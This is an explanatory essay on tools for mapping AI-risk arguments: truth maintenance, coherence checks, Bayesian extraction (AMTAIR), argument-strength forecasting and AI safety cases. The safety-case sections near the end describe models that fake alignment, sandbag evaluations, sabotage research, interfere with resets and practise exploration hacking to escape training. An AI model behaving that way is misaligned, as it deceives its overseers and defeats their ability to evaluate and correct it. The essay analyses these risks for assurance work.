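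When a study is discredited, the map should show which of the claims that rely on it still have other support. AI researchers have written programs for this since the 1970s. These programs, called truth maintenance systems, record the reasons for each claim.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that Jon Doyle published in 1979. Each claim in it is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed, which is different from believed false). A claim is in if at least one of its justifications holds. A justification can require some claims to be in and others to be out. For example, the justification for "the model will behave well after release" might require "it behaved well in tests" to be in and "it can tell when it is in a test" to be out. If someone establishes that the model can tell when it is in a test, the conclusion goes out.

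Doyle's system also forbids circular support. Suppose a survey of experts cites a forecast, the forecast cites the survey, and both relied on a study that has now failed. A program that only checks whether each claim still has a supporter would keep both, because each supports the other. Doyle's system requires support to trace back to something outside the circle, so it no longer accepts either claim.

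Doyle's system works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which is its main weakness for mapping a debate. If two claims clash, it drops an assumption behind one of them. De Kleer ran into this problem when writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program starts from the assumption that every component works and derives contradictory predictions. It has to keep both predictions at once because it uses the contradiction to narrow down which component is broken.

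De Kleer's program labels each claim with every alternative set of assumptions from which it follows. If an assumption fails, the program deletes the sets that contain it and checks whether the claim has any sets left.

In the compute dispute, for example, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates rely on the assumption that labs' research compute is one third of their training compute. Suppose also that a survey of lab researchers, invented for this example, independently supports the claim that compute and labour are complements. The bottleneck claim relies on this complementarity and on φ being at most 1, meaning that better algorithms don't make further improvements too much easier to find. Now suppose new accounts show that the one-third ratio was badly wrong.

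| Claim | Sets of assumptions before | Sets after the ratio fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and labour are substitutes. | ratio + raw-compute model | none |
| Compute and labour are complements. | ratio + experiments model; or survey | survey |
| A shortage of compute will prevent a software-only intelligence explosion. | ratio + experiments model + φ at most 1; or survey + φ at most 1 | survey + φ at most 1 |

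The substitutes claim loses its justification, but the complements claim and the bottleneck claim that relies on it still stand. If the map had recorded only that all three depend on Whitfill and Wu's study, it would have given them the same status.

Durland's rule flags everything that depends on a failed assumption, so it flags all three claims here, while de Kleer's labels show only one as unjustified. A map should show both results, with one mark for claims that have no justification left and a milder one for claims that have lost one justification but still have another. The milder mark is needed because the labels ignore how strong the remaining justification is. If the survey had only 12 respondents, the complements claim would still be labeled justified, but a person should review it. People also need to check the claims that a failed study had counted against. If the complexity brake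 turned out to rest on bad data, the amplification premise would stand again, and a program that followed only "relies on" links would miss this.

De Kleer's labels also limit the effect of contradictions. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a single one would let the map support any claim. De Kleer's system records the contradictory assumptions as a "nogood", a combination that no conclusion may rely on. In the example, before the ratio failed, the ratio and both of Whitfill and Wu's models formed a nogood, because together they imply that compute and labour are both substitutes and complements. A conclusion that needed all three would lose its justification, but conclusions that need only one of the models are unaffected, so readers can still explore either model.

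Each added assumption doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 assumptions allow more than a million. The system keeps this manageable by storing only the smallest sets of assumptions that justify each claim. But it can't detect a dependence that nobody recorded. If the survey team had chosen its questions after reading Whitfill and Wu, the survey's support would not be fully independent, but the table would look the same.

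### Checking whether one person's views are coherent

The same map can test a reader's own views. Gregor Betz's theory of dialectical structures treats a debate as a pool of sentences, each with its negation, and a set of deductively valid arguments connecting them. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, use it to model how people adjust their principles and their particular judgements to each other. A position is the set of sentences that a person accepts, and to reject a sentence is to accept its negation. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish two standards:

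- A position is **minimally consistent** if it never includes both a sentence and its negation.
- A position that takes a side on every sentence is **consistent** if it is minimally consistent and accepts the conclusion of every argument whose premises it accepts. A position with gaps is consistent if there is some way to fill the gaps that meets this standard.

Here is the argument from *AI Survival Stories* with two invented premises added:

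1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. AI systems will destroy humanity.
4. Extremely powerful AI systems would try to destroy humanity.
5. Nothing would stop extremely powerful AI systems from destroying humanity if they tried.

Suppose sentences 1 and 2 imply 3, and sentences 4 and 5 imply 2. Someone who accepts 1 and 2 but rejects 3 is minimally consistent but clearly not consistent. Someone who accepts 1, 4 and 5, rejects 3, and has no opinion about 2 is also inconsistent. Accepting 2 would commit them to 3, which they reject, and rejecting 2 would contradict what 4 and 5 imply. A program that checked the arguments one by one would miss this inconsistency, because the person doesn't accept all the premises of any argument while rejecting its conclusion.

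The method can also show people what their views commit them to. Anyone who accepts 1 and rejects 3 must reject 2, and so must reject 4 or 5, though the arguments don't determine which. One optimist may think powerful AI systems won't want to harm people, while another may think people will be able to stop the systems. Both agree that humanity will survive, but they would want to fund different research. Someone who thinks humanity won't survive can ask each optimist about the premise they reject, since that is the crux of their disagreement.

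Consistency is an easy test to pass. The five sentences allow 32 positions that take a side on everything, and the two arguments rule out only 8. The remaining 24 include some very strange views. The arguments must also be deductively valid, and few arguments about AI are until someone writes out the missing premises. In return, the software can work out some links automatically, so nobody can draw those links backwards. *Base objects*, which documents a program based on the theory, explains that the relations between arguments follow from their premises and conclusions. If the conclusion of one argument is a premise of another, the first supports the second, and if it is the negation of a premise, the first attacks the second.

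This scheme can't represent an undercut, because the theory assumes that every argument is valid. To include Müller and Cannon's objection, the map-maker would write separate sentences for the two senses of "intelligence". The extinction argument is then valid only if both premises use the same sense. Someone who accepts the singularity claim for general intelligence and the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence can consistently reject the conclusion.

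The check can be unfair to people who think in probabilities. Suppose an argument has five independent premises and a reader thinks each is 85% likely. The probability that all five are true is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The reader can therefore reasonably believe each premise and still doubt the conclusion, but the program would report an inconsistency. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the model could be extended to arguments that make their conclusions likely rather than certain, but leave this for later work.

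### How far to trust the verdict

All these results depend on which arguments people have entered. Adding one argument to the Chalmers map changed the amplification premise from accepted to rejected. Dung describes his theory as an account of the old saying that "The one who has the last word laughs best", and the last argument on a map may come from whoever had time to add it. A map-maker can favour one side by looking harder for objections to the other, without entering anything false.

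The rules also ignore how strong each argument is. If the objection about resources has no answer, the amplification premise is defeated even if Chalmers has excellent replies to the other three. A weak objection that nobody has answered has the same effect as a decisive one, and ten objections have no more effect than one. Counting them would not help, since ten objections might all repeat the same point. In *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods*, Betz criticises theories that class arguments simply as defeated or undefeated, because some claims in a debate are better justified than others. Betz instead treats arguments as constraints on how strongly a person may believe each claim. Other methods give each argument a numerical strength.

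Even without numbers, a program can show how fragile a verdict is by deleting each argument in turn and recalculating. In the Chalmers map at step 2, with one-way attacks, deleting any one of the four replies removes the amplification premise from the only preferred extension, while deleting any one of the four objections changes nothing. A reader with limited time for that map would therefore do better to review the replies.

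## Adding probabilities and deriving forecasts

Somebody has to add numbers to the map before a funder can use it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because a list of the claims that survive their objections isn't enough. The numbers can be probabilities, which must obey rules that follow partly from the links, or argument strengths, which a program calculates from the support and opposition each claim receives. People easily confuse the two because both run from 0 to 1.

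### What the links imply for probabilities

Some links limit the probabilities a person can coherently give to the claims they join:

| Relation | Rule |
|---|---|
| X is inconsistent with Y | P(X) + P(Y) ≤ 1 |
| X contradicts Y | P(X) + P(Y) = 1 |
| Y strictly requires X | P(Y) ≤ P(X) |
| X and Y together are sufficient for Z | P(Z) ≥ P(X) + P(Y) − 1 |

If X and Y are never both true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If Y strictly requires X, then X is true whenever Y is, so Y can't be more probable than X.

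The other links imply much less. The bottleneck claim relies on compute and labour being complements, but it could be true for another reason, so a forecaster can coherently give it a probability of 0.7 and the complements claim 0.5. If X is only evidence for Y, Y must be more probable when X is true than when X is false, but this alone puts no limit on P(X) or P(Y). A "reports finding" link implies nothing about whether the finding is true.

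To see the rules at work, suppose a forecaster gives these invented figures:

- **A:** AI systems will fully automate AI research before 2030. (0.30)
- **B:** They will first do so after 2040. (0.50)
- **C:** They will not do so before 2030. (0.60)
- **D:** They will do so before 2028. (0.35)

| Claims | Relation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | inconsistent | 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, which is allowed |
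| A and C | contradict each other | 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, but the sum should be 1 |
| B and C | B requires C | 0.50 is below 0.60, which is allowed |
| D and A | D requires A | 0.35 is above 0.30, which is not allowed |

Raising A to 0.40 would fix both errors. So would raising C to 0.70 and lowering D to 0.30. The rules show that the figures clash, but the forecaster has to decide which to change.

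Checking claims in pairs can miss an error. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to AI companies running short of chips first, 0.4 to electricity first and 0.4 to data first. Any two of these add up to 0.8, but all three add up to 1.2, which is over the limit of 1. A full check involves listing every combination of true and false claims that the links allow, then looking for a way to divide a total probability of 1 among the combinations that matches the forecaster's figures. If there is none, the figures are incoherent.

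The rule for joint premises also removes the unfairness of a plain consistency check. If the reader is 85% sure of each of five premises, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, so the reader only has to give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.25.

### AMTAIR: from a text to a network of probabilities

Filling in the probabilities by hand was one of MTAIR's main difficulties. Meyer's thesis describes a program meant to do most of the work, called AMTAIR, for "Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling". The chapter *AMTAIR* sets out the steps:

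1. A language model reads a text and writes its claims in Argdown, with each cause indented below its effect.
2. The program generates a question for every probability that the network needs.
3. A language model answers the questions, using the author's figures where there are any and its own estimates elsewhere. Meyer calls the result BayesDown, which is Argdown with a table of probabilities attached to each claim.
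4. The program turns the tables into a Bayesian network and draws it as an interactive diagram.

Meyer applied this to Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. The network has 23 nodes and 29 links, and the program generated over 100 probability questions. One node is the decision to deploy a possibly misaligned system. If the incentives to build such systems are strong, its probability is 0.90 when the AI deceives people and 0.75 when it doesn't. If the incentives are weak, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30.

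The program fills in any missing probabilities with the most uncertain value, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no claim. Meyer describes these estimates as conservative, but 0.5 is a very high probability for the permanent disempowerment of humanity. It would be safer to give a range based on the links. For example, if a claim strictly requires another whose probability is 0.3, its own probability is between 0 and 0.3.

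### How "supports" becomes "causes"

Meyer's instructions to the language model redefine Argdown's plus sign, which normally marks support, as a causal link. The code that reads the file uses the plus and minus signs only to measure how far each line is indented, so replacing every plus sign with a minus sign would not change the network's arrows.

An objection can still affect the numbers if the language model makes its target less probable. But nothing in the network marks it as an objection, so a program can't use the network to work out which arguments survive the objections to them. The network also doesn't show whether an objection attacks a claim or undercuts the inference to it.

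Treating support as causation can also give bad policy advice. Suppose a lab reports that a model misled its testers, which supports the claim that the model has hidden goals. Hidden goals may have caused the behaviour described in the report, but the report didn't cause them. A network with an arrow from the report to the goals can still be used to calculate how much the report should raise someone's suspicion. But if an analyst uses it to predict the effect of a policy, it implies that banning such reports would make hidden goals less likely. This matters because Meyer wants governments to use these networks to compare policies.

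### Errors in the published numbers

A Bayesian network has to satisfy one more rule. The probability of an outcome is its probability if a condition holds, times the probability of the condition, plus the same product for the case in which the condition fails. In Meyer's published excerpt from the Carlsmith network, the probability of permanent human disempowerment is 0.208. An existential catastrophe has a probability of 0.95 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of catastrophe should therefore be

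0.208 × 0.95 + 0.792 × 0 ≈ 0.198

The catastrophe node states 0.05, about a quarter of that. To get 0.05, disempowerment would need a probability of about 0.053. Meyer gives 0.05 as Carlsmith's overall estimate in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, so the 0.208 is probably the mistake. (The six premises listed there multiply to 0.064, which doesn't match either.)

An error of this size would change the advice a policymaker gets. In one of Meyer's illustrations, a safety certificate for new AI systems cuts the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%. If the risk started at 19.8%, the same proportional cut would leave it at nearly 5%, about the same as Meyer's figure without the certificate.

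Meyer's test example, a standard textbook network in which rain and a sprinkler both make the grass wet, has an error too. The probability of rain is 0.2. The sprinkler is on with a probability of 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't, so the overall probability that it is on is 0.322. The published table instead gives 0.322 as the probability of wet grass and 0.448 as the probability that the sprinkler is on. The correct figure for wet grass is about 0.453, so it looks as if the two were swapped.

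Meyer lists checking that probabilities are consistent as one of the program's steps, but elsewhere leaves detecting inconsistencies to a future system. The published version contains both errors, which a few lines of code would have caught.

### How little validation AMTAIR has had

Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer each spent four to six hours extracting the causes and probabilities from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how current AI could contribute to existential risk. Meyer reports that they agreed closely on the structure, but that their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. For example, the paper's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably be read as a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

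The program took less than two minutes on the same paper. Meyer says its probabilities for Carlsmith's argument fell within the range of expert readings, but gives no scores. If readings can differ by 30 points, this test is easy to pass. Meyer describes comprehensive validation as future work, and the summary of results consists mostly of predictions about what such a study "would likely reveal". The *Discussion* chapter lists adversarial tests that nobody had yet run, such as texts with circular or contradictory arguments.

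In the same chapter, Meyer argues that without imperfect extraction there would usually be no formal model at all, because people rarely take the time to build one. This is a good reason to use the program for first drafts of a map's structure, which a reader can compare with the text, but a weaker reason to trust the probabilities, since two careful readers of the same text didn't agree on them.

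### Argument strength and why it is not a probability

An argument's strength starts as a base score from 0 to 1, which a formula raises or lowers according to the strength of the arguments for and against it. The calculation needs no tables of conditional probabilities. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, 0 means total rejection of an argument and 1 means total acceptance.

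One widely used formula is DF-QuAD, short for "Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate". It first combines the attackers of a claim, whose strengths are a₁, a₂ and so on, into one number:

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

It combines the supporters into a number S in the same way. A or S is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. If b is the claim's base score, then:

- strength = b − b × (A − S), if A is at least as large as S
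- strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if S is larger

*Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) gives the example of a claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.1 and one attacker of strength 0.7. The attacker is stronger by 0.6, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) notes that the time needed to compute argument strengths usually grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. For a Bayesian network with many connections, computation time can grow exponentially with the network's size.

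But 0.2 doesn't mean that the claim has a 20% chance of being true. For example, the claims that AI will fully automate AI research before 2030 and that it will first do so after 2040 can't both be true. If each has a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.6 and no attackers, DF-QuAD gives both a strength of 0.8, but they can't both have an 80% chance of being true. Making the claims attack each other doesn't help, because DF-QuAD has to score a claim's attackers before the claim itself, so it couldn't score either one.

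The formula also raises a claim's strength when someone repeats an argument, though repeating a known reason shouldn't change a probability. If someone adds a second supporter of strength 0.6 to one of these claims, the claim's strength rises from 0.8 to 0.92, even if the new argument only rewords the old one.

A third difference is the starting point, since a tennis player might have a 50% chance of winning the next match but only a 20% chance of winning the tournament. Gorur and colleagues therefore treat the forecast as a separate number from the strength, which shows whether a forecaster's arguments on balance count for or against the event. They compare the forecast with the expected probability.

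Other researchers have been less careful. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) introduced a method called ArgLLM. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores them, then a formula such as DF-QuAD uses the scores to calculate the claim's strength. One of the paper's diagrams labels this strength as a confidence value. The method counts a claim as true if its strength is above 0.5, a threshold the researchers didn't test or tune.

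To use strengths as probabilities, someone would have to collect many claims whose truth is now known and see how often those with a strength of about 0.8 were true. Another approach is to work with probabilities from the start. *Forecasting with jury-based probabilistic argumentation*, by Toni, Rago and Cyras, combines arguments with several people's probability estimates.

### Testing argument graphs on human forecasts

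Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, used argument strength to block forecasts that clash with the forecaster's own reasons. In their example, people estimate the probability that the organisers will cancel or postpone the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. Someone proposes 75%, citing a poll in which most of the Japanese public wanted the Games cancelled or postponed. Others give reasons for a higher or lower figure, and arguments for and against those reasons.

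Each forecaster votes on the arguments, and DF-QuAD uses the votes to calculate the strength of each reason. The forecaster's confidence score is the average strength of the reasons to raise the forecast minus the average strength of the reasons to lower it. If the score is −0.5, the forecaster may lower the 75% forecast by up to half, to 37.5%, but may not raise it.

This rule works badly for rare events. The highest possible score is 1, so a forecaster can at most double the proposed figure. If the proposal is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, nobody can go above 10% in that round, however strong the arguments are.

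Irwin and colleagues tested the method by simulating four past debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The data contained 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments from 242 users. The users had never voted on arguments, so software inferred about 4,700 votes from their comments. If a user hadn't mentioned an argument, the vote was a neutral 0.5. When a forecast broke the method's rules, the software replaced it with the nearest permitted one.

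The table gives the Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Debate | Original forecasts | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1187 | 0.1013 |
| 2 | 0.1741 | 0.2160 |
| 3 | 0.0227 | 0.0121 |
| 4 | 0.5518 | 0.5263 |
| All | 0.2170 | 0.2039 |

Scores improved in three debates and got worse in one. Irwin and colleagues give the average improvement as 33%, but the overall scores in their table differ by only 6%. They report that the rules blocked 82% of the forecasts, a large share for a method meant to catch lapses in reasoning.

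The arguments may not explain the gain. In each round, the proposed figure was the average of the users' forecasts, and every replacement moved a forecast closer to it. Pulling extreme forecasts towards the average often reduces errors by itself. A better comparison would be with forecasts moved by the same amounts without using the arguments.

In *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur and colleagues dropped incoherent forecasts instead of replacing them. They asked visitors at a London science festival to forecast three events, including whether Nvidia would become the world's most profitable company by the end of September 2024. Filtering raised the average forecast for Nvidia from about 60% to 77%, closer to the 80% on the forecasting site Metaculus. However, only 6 of 38 forecasts remained, and the filter used Metaculus's 80% to decide which were coherent. The study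 didn't compare the forecasts with what happened.

They also asked people recruited online whether forecasts fitted the arguments behind them. The answers matched their definition of coherence in 96 of 184 cases, or 52%. Many people would probably not understand why such a program had rejected their forecast, though this doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

### Testing argument graphs on language models

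*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) tested whether language models forecast better when they pool their arguments. It used 2,923 claims from Good Judgment Open, 388 from Metaculus, and six older models whose training data ended before the events. ArgLLM produced a graph of arguments for each claim, sometimes drawing on summaries of news articles. A program then combined graphs from different models by merging similar arguments, which reduces repetition.

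The results varied widely. News articles raised Gemma-2's accuracy on the Metaculus claims from 68% to 81%, but in one setting they lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the other claims from 75% to 44%. Merging Llama 3's arguments with Gemma's gave an accuracy of up to 78%, compared with 75% and 57% for the two models separately. When the graphs also had a second layer of arguments about the first, merging Llama 3's arguments with Mixtral's gave an accuracy of 43% in one setting, compared with 63% and 56% separately.

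Gorur and colleagues found that pooling helped most when the models drew on different sources. Similarly, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given the same evidence tend to copy each other and do little better as a group than one model alone.

A more basic question is whether the argument graph beats simply asking the model. *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* includes direct answers from four of the models, apparently on the same 2,923 claims. In this table, every claim in an argument graph starts with a base score of 0.5, and the models have no news articles:

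| Model | Direct answer | One layer of arguments | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| Mixtral | 75% | 67% | 56% |
| Llama 3 | 75% | 78% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 74% | 69% |

One layer helped two models and hurt the other two, and the second layer made all four worse. Even the better scores may not be impressive. The claims came from 595 questions, many of them multiple choice. If each question has one correct answer, a program that always answered "false" would be right about 80% of the time, because about that share of the claims are false.

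Accuracy can also rise because a method skips hard questions. When Gorur and colleagues kept only the answers that agreed with the model's own arguments, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. But this left 1,716 of the 2,923 claims, and those may have been the easier ones.

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) made the comparison with a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave it 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates, such as which side won over more of the audience or whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case. The transcripts didn't include the result.

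| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.64% |
| ArgLLM, one layer | 65.69% |
| Direct answer from the language model | 74.38% |
| Most common of five answers | 76.44% |
| Direct answer from a decision model | 76.99% |
| Han and colleagues' own method, two layers | 78.41% |

ArgLLM did almost 9 percentage points worse than the direct answer, even with its better setting. It generates its own arguments for and against the outcome, which may not be the ones that swayed the audience or the judges. Han and colleagues' method instead generates arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the debate. It also replaces the neutral base score of 0.5 with the direct prediction of a decision model, which outputs probabilities for fixed answers instead of text.

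Most of the new method's accuracy comes from the decision model's prediction. When a neutral base score replaced that prediction, accuracy fell to 74.75%, about the same as the language model's direct answer. Adding the argument graph to the prediction raised accuracy by 1.42 points. The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors but introduced 33.

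Han and colleagues also gave the language model the same arguments as plain text and asked it to decide. It scored 73.92%, so the formula used the arguments better than the model did. Even so, the most promising use of an argument graph here is to adjust an uncertain direct forecast, and anyone who tries this should report the direct forecast too. None of these tests involved forecasts about AI risk, whose outcomes may be decades away.

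### Choosing which claims to forecast

A large map contains far more claims than anyone can forecast carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional trees to find the most informative claims. A forecaster estimates the probability of an outcome, the probability of an earlier event, and the probability of the outcome both if that event happens and if it doesn't.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces one of the institute's trees from 2024, in which experts gave AI a 17% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The last column below shows how far the answer to each question would move the 17% on average, weighting the two possible changes by their probability. This measure is not the institute's own.

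| Event | Probability | Extinction risk if it happens | Extinction risk if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" by 2030 | 37% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 7.1 points |
| An AI system's power-seeking serves as a warning by 2050 | 54% | 23.4% | 10.5% | 6.4 points |
| Nobody has built an aligned, generally capable AI by 2070 | 46% | 25.0% | 13.7% | 5.5 points |

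The first question is the most useful of the three because it has the largest average effect and will be answered soonest. An event that would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen would score low. According to Meyer, questions chosen with conditional trees had nine times the information value of standard questions from forecasting sites.

The figures in the first row are slightly inconsistent, since combining them gives 0.37 × 31.6% + 0.63 × 14.3% ≈ 20.7%, not 17%. But this doesn't prove any expert was incoherent, because group averages can break the rule even if every member follows it. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and the outcome a 10% chance if it happens, another gives 90% for both, and both think the outcome is impossible otherwise. Their forecasts are 1% and 81%, which average 41%, but multiplying their average answers gives only 25%. A program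 should therefore check each person's figures before averaging them.

A typed map can supply candidates for such a tree. The map-maker works back from the forecast to the disputed claims it relies on. Many of these are too vague to settle, such as Yann LeCun's claim that people can use good AI systems against rogue ones. For each vague claim, the map-maker has to find an event that would be evidence for or against it, such as AI defences stopping most attacks in a public hacking contest by 2028, and record that event with its own "supports" or "attacks" link.

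That link needs checking as carefully as any other, because an event can be easy to forecast and still be weak evidence about the claim. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy might both expect the defences to win the contest, and Yampolskiy might add that a win would show nothing about a superintelligence. In that case a win would leave their disagreement unchanged, and the map-maker should look for another event.

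## Mapping the argument that an AI system is safe

Developers and governments are turning to safety cases to decide whether a company can release a particular model, because estimates of the risk from AI in general are too broad for that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from carmaking to healthcare have followed. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram with typed links.

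### How engineers draw a safety case

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is one of the most widely used notations for safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. The ACWG, a volunteer group of safety engineers, maintains the standard that defines it, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021).

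In GSN, a goal is a claim that the author has to establish. A strategy explains how the goals below it together support the goal above, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Other nodes record context, assumptions and justifications. A "supported by" link runs from a goal down to what supports it, the opposite direction from a "supports" link. An "in context of" link connects a goal or strategy to the conditions under which it is meant to hold.

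Feakins and colleagues use GSN to argue that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazards. One is that the model helps somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the other is that it only pretends to share its developer's aims. This table simplifies the weapons branch and adds an invented context and challenge:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
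| Goal 1: The system does not lead to catastrophic impact. | supported by | Strategy: Consider each hazard in turn. |
| Strategy | supported by | Goal 2: The developer has controlled the weapons hazard. |
| Goal 2 | supported by | Solution: Test results for the safeguards |
| Goal 2 | in context of | Context: Customers can use the model only through the company's servers. |
| Counter solution: A report of users getting round the safeguards | challenges | Goal 2 |

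If the company later lets people download the model, the context no longer holds and the argument doesn't apply, even though all its evidence is still correct. Defining the context can be hard for AI. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. Long argues that applying their methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions.

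The "challenges" link was added to GSN later. It starts from a counter goal or a counter solution. *Dialectic Extension*, which documents a program for drawing GSN diagrams, explains that a diagram's author can then mark the challenged node, or one of its links, as defeated. A person decides this, whereas Dung's rules calculate which arguments survive.

The main alternative is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which has fewer symbols. Its argument nodes explain why the material below a claim is enough to establish it. A decomposition splits a claim into parts, a substitution replaces it with one that is easier to test, and an evidence incorporation connects it to data. A side-claim attached to the argument node states an assumption behind the step, for example that the parts of a decomposition cover every case.

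| Purpose | GSN | CAE | Minimal set for a debate map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert something | goal | claim | claim |
| Explain a step | strategy, justification | argument, side-claim | inference node, extra premise |
| Point to data | solution | evidence | source |
| Record a doubt | counter goal, counter solution | defeater | claim with an "attacks" link |

A defeater is a recorded reason why a step may fail. It can target the conclusion or, like an undercut, the step that leads to it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask safety case developers to search for defeaters systematically. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues write that a claim targeted by a defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, until someone refutes the defeater or explicitly accepts it as a remaining doubt.

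### A safety case for cyber risk, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one of the first detailed examples for AI. It is an "inability" argument, which means that the model is supposed to be safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm. Developers relied heavily on such arguments at the time, but a model that passes the tests needs a different one. The template uses CAE:

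1. **Top claim.** Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit, because they thought nobody could yet measure the risk reliably enough to check one.
2. **Decomposition.** The system doesn't help people carry out conventional cyberattacks, and it poses no risk of novel ones. The side-claim that these two categories cover everything is true by definition.
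3. **Risk models.** The conventional branch splits into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no security expertise looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer has to test at least the easiest combinations, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
4. **Proxy tasks.** Nobody can test the model on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
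5. **Evidence.** The developer reports the scores. It also has to show that the testers got the best out of the model, for example by giving it tools and extra training, and that the model didn't deliberately underperform.

Several side-claims have no evidence behind them. Goemans and colleagues assume, for instance, that they have identified every important way a test could underestimate a model. They also record defeaters: evaluators may favour tasks the model does badly on, because the company wants to release it; governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer can't test for them; and a hostile state may have better training data than the testers do.

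The weakest claim in the argument is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. The evidence for it is that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the system offline in an emergency. All three measures could work perfectly even if the claim were false, because they concern what the developer does after a novel attack appears.

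Feakins and colleagues object that this claim is joined to its evidence without an argument node. Writing out the missing argument shows that it needs the premise that the developer can respond before an attack does serious harm. Barrett and colleagues allow one day to detect an attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the system offline. Whether seven days is fast enough depends on the attack, and nobody knows what a novel attack will look like. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater themselves, and add that a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

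### A safety case with blank evidence boxes

Inability arguments won't work for systems that could cause a catastrophe if they tried. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines what a developer could argue instead. Its hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report, and is then reset. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

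The developer trains the agent through debates between two AI systems. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other judges how likely each of those is, and a simulated human judge helps to decide the reward. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The safety case has four key claims:

| Key claim | Proposed evidence | One of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. | Further training brings little improvement. | The agent may have avoided some winning strategies. |
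| An agent that plays well gives few wrong answers. | A mathematical proof about the game, and trial debates with people | Human judges may share biases that nobody has noticed. |
| The error rate stays low when the company uses the agent. | Training continues during use. | The company may configure that training badly. |
| So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm. | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Errors may add up over several runs. |

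The last claim depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, that 1% of them are bad, and that successful sabotage requires 50 bad actions. An average run contains 10 bad actions, but five runs together contain 50, so the argument fails if the agent can coordinate its errors across runs. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this coordination, and Buhl and colleagues record as a defeater the possibility that the agent interferes with the reset.

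Buhl and colleagues consider the first key claim a bigger problem. An agent might refuse to try certain strategies during training so that the training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. The developer would see performance level off and conclude that the agent had learned to play well. They call this exploration hacking, and they list ideas for detecting it but say that nobody knows how to rule it out reliably. They also left an evidence box blank under the claim that exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong here, because that claim was "mostly a hunch".

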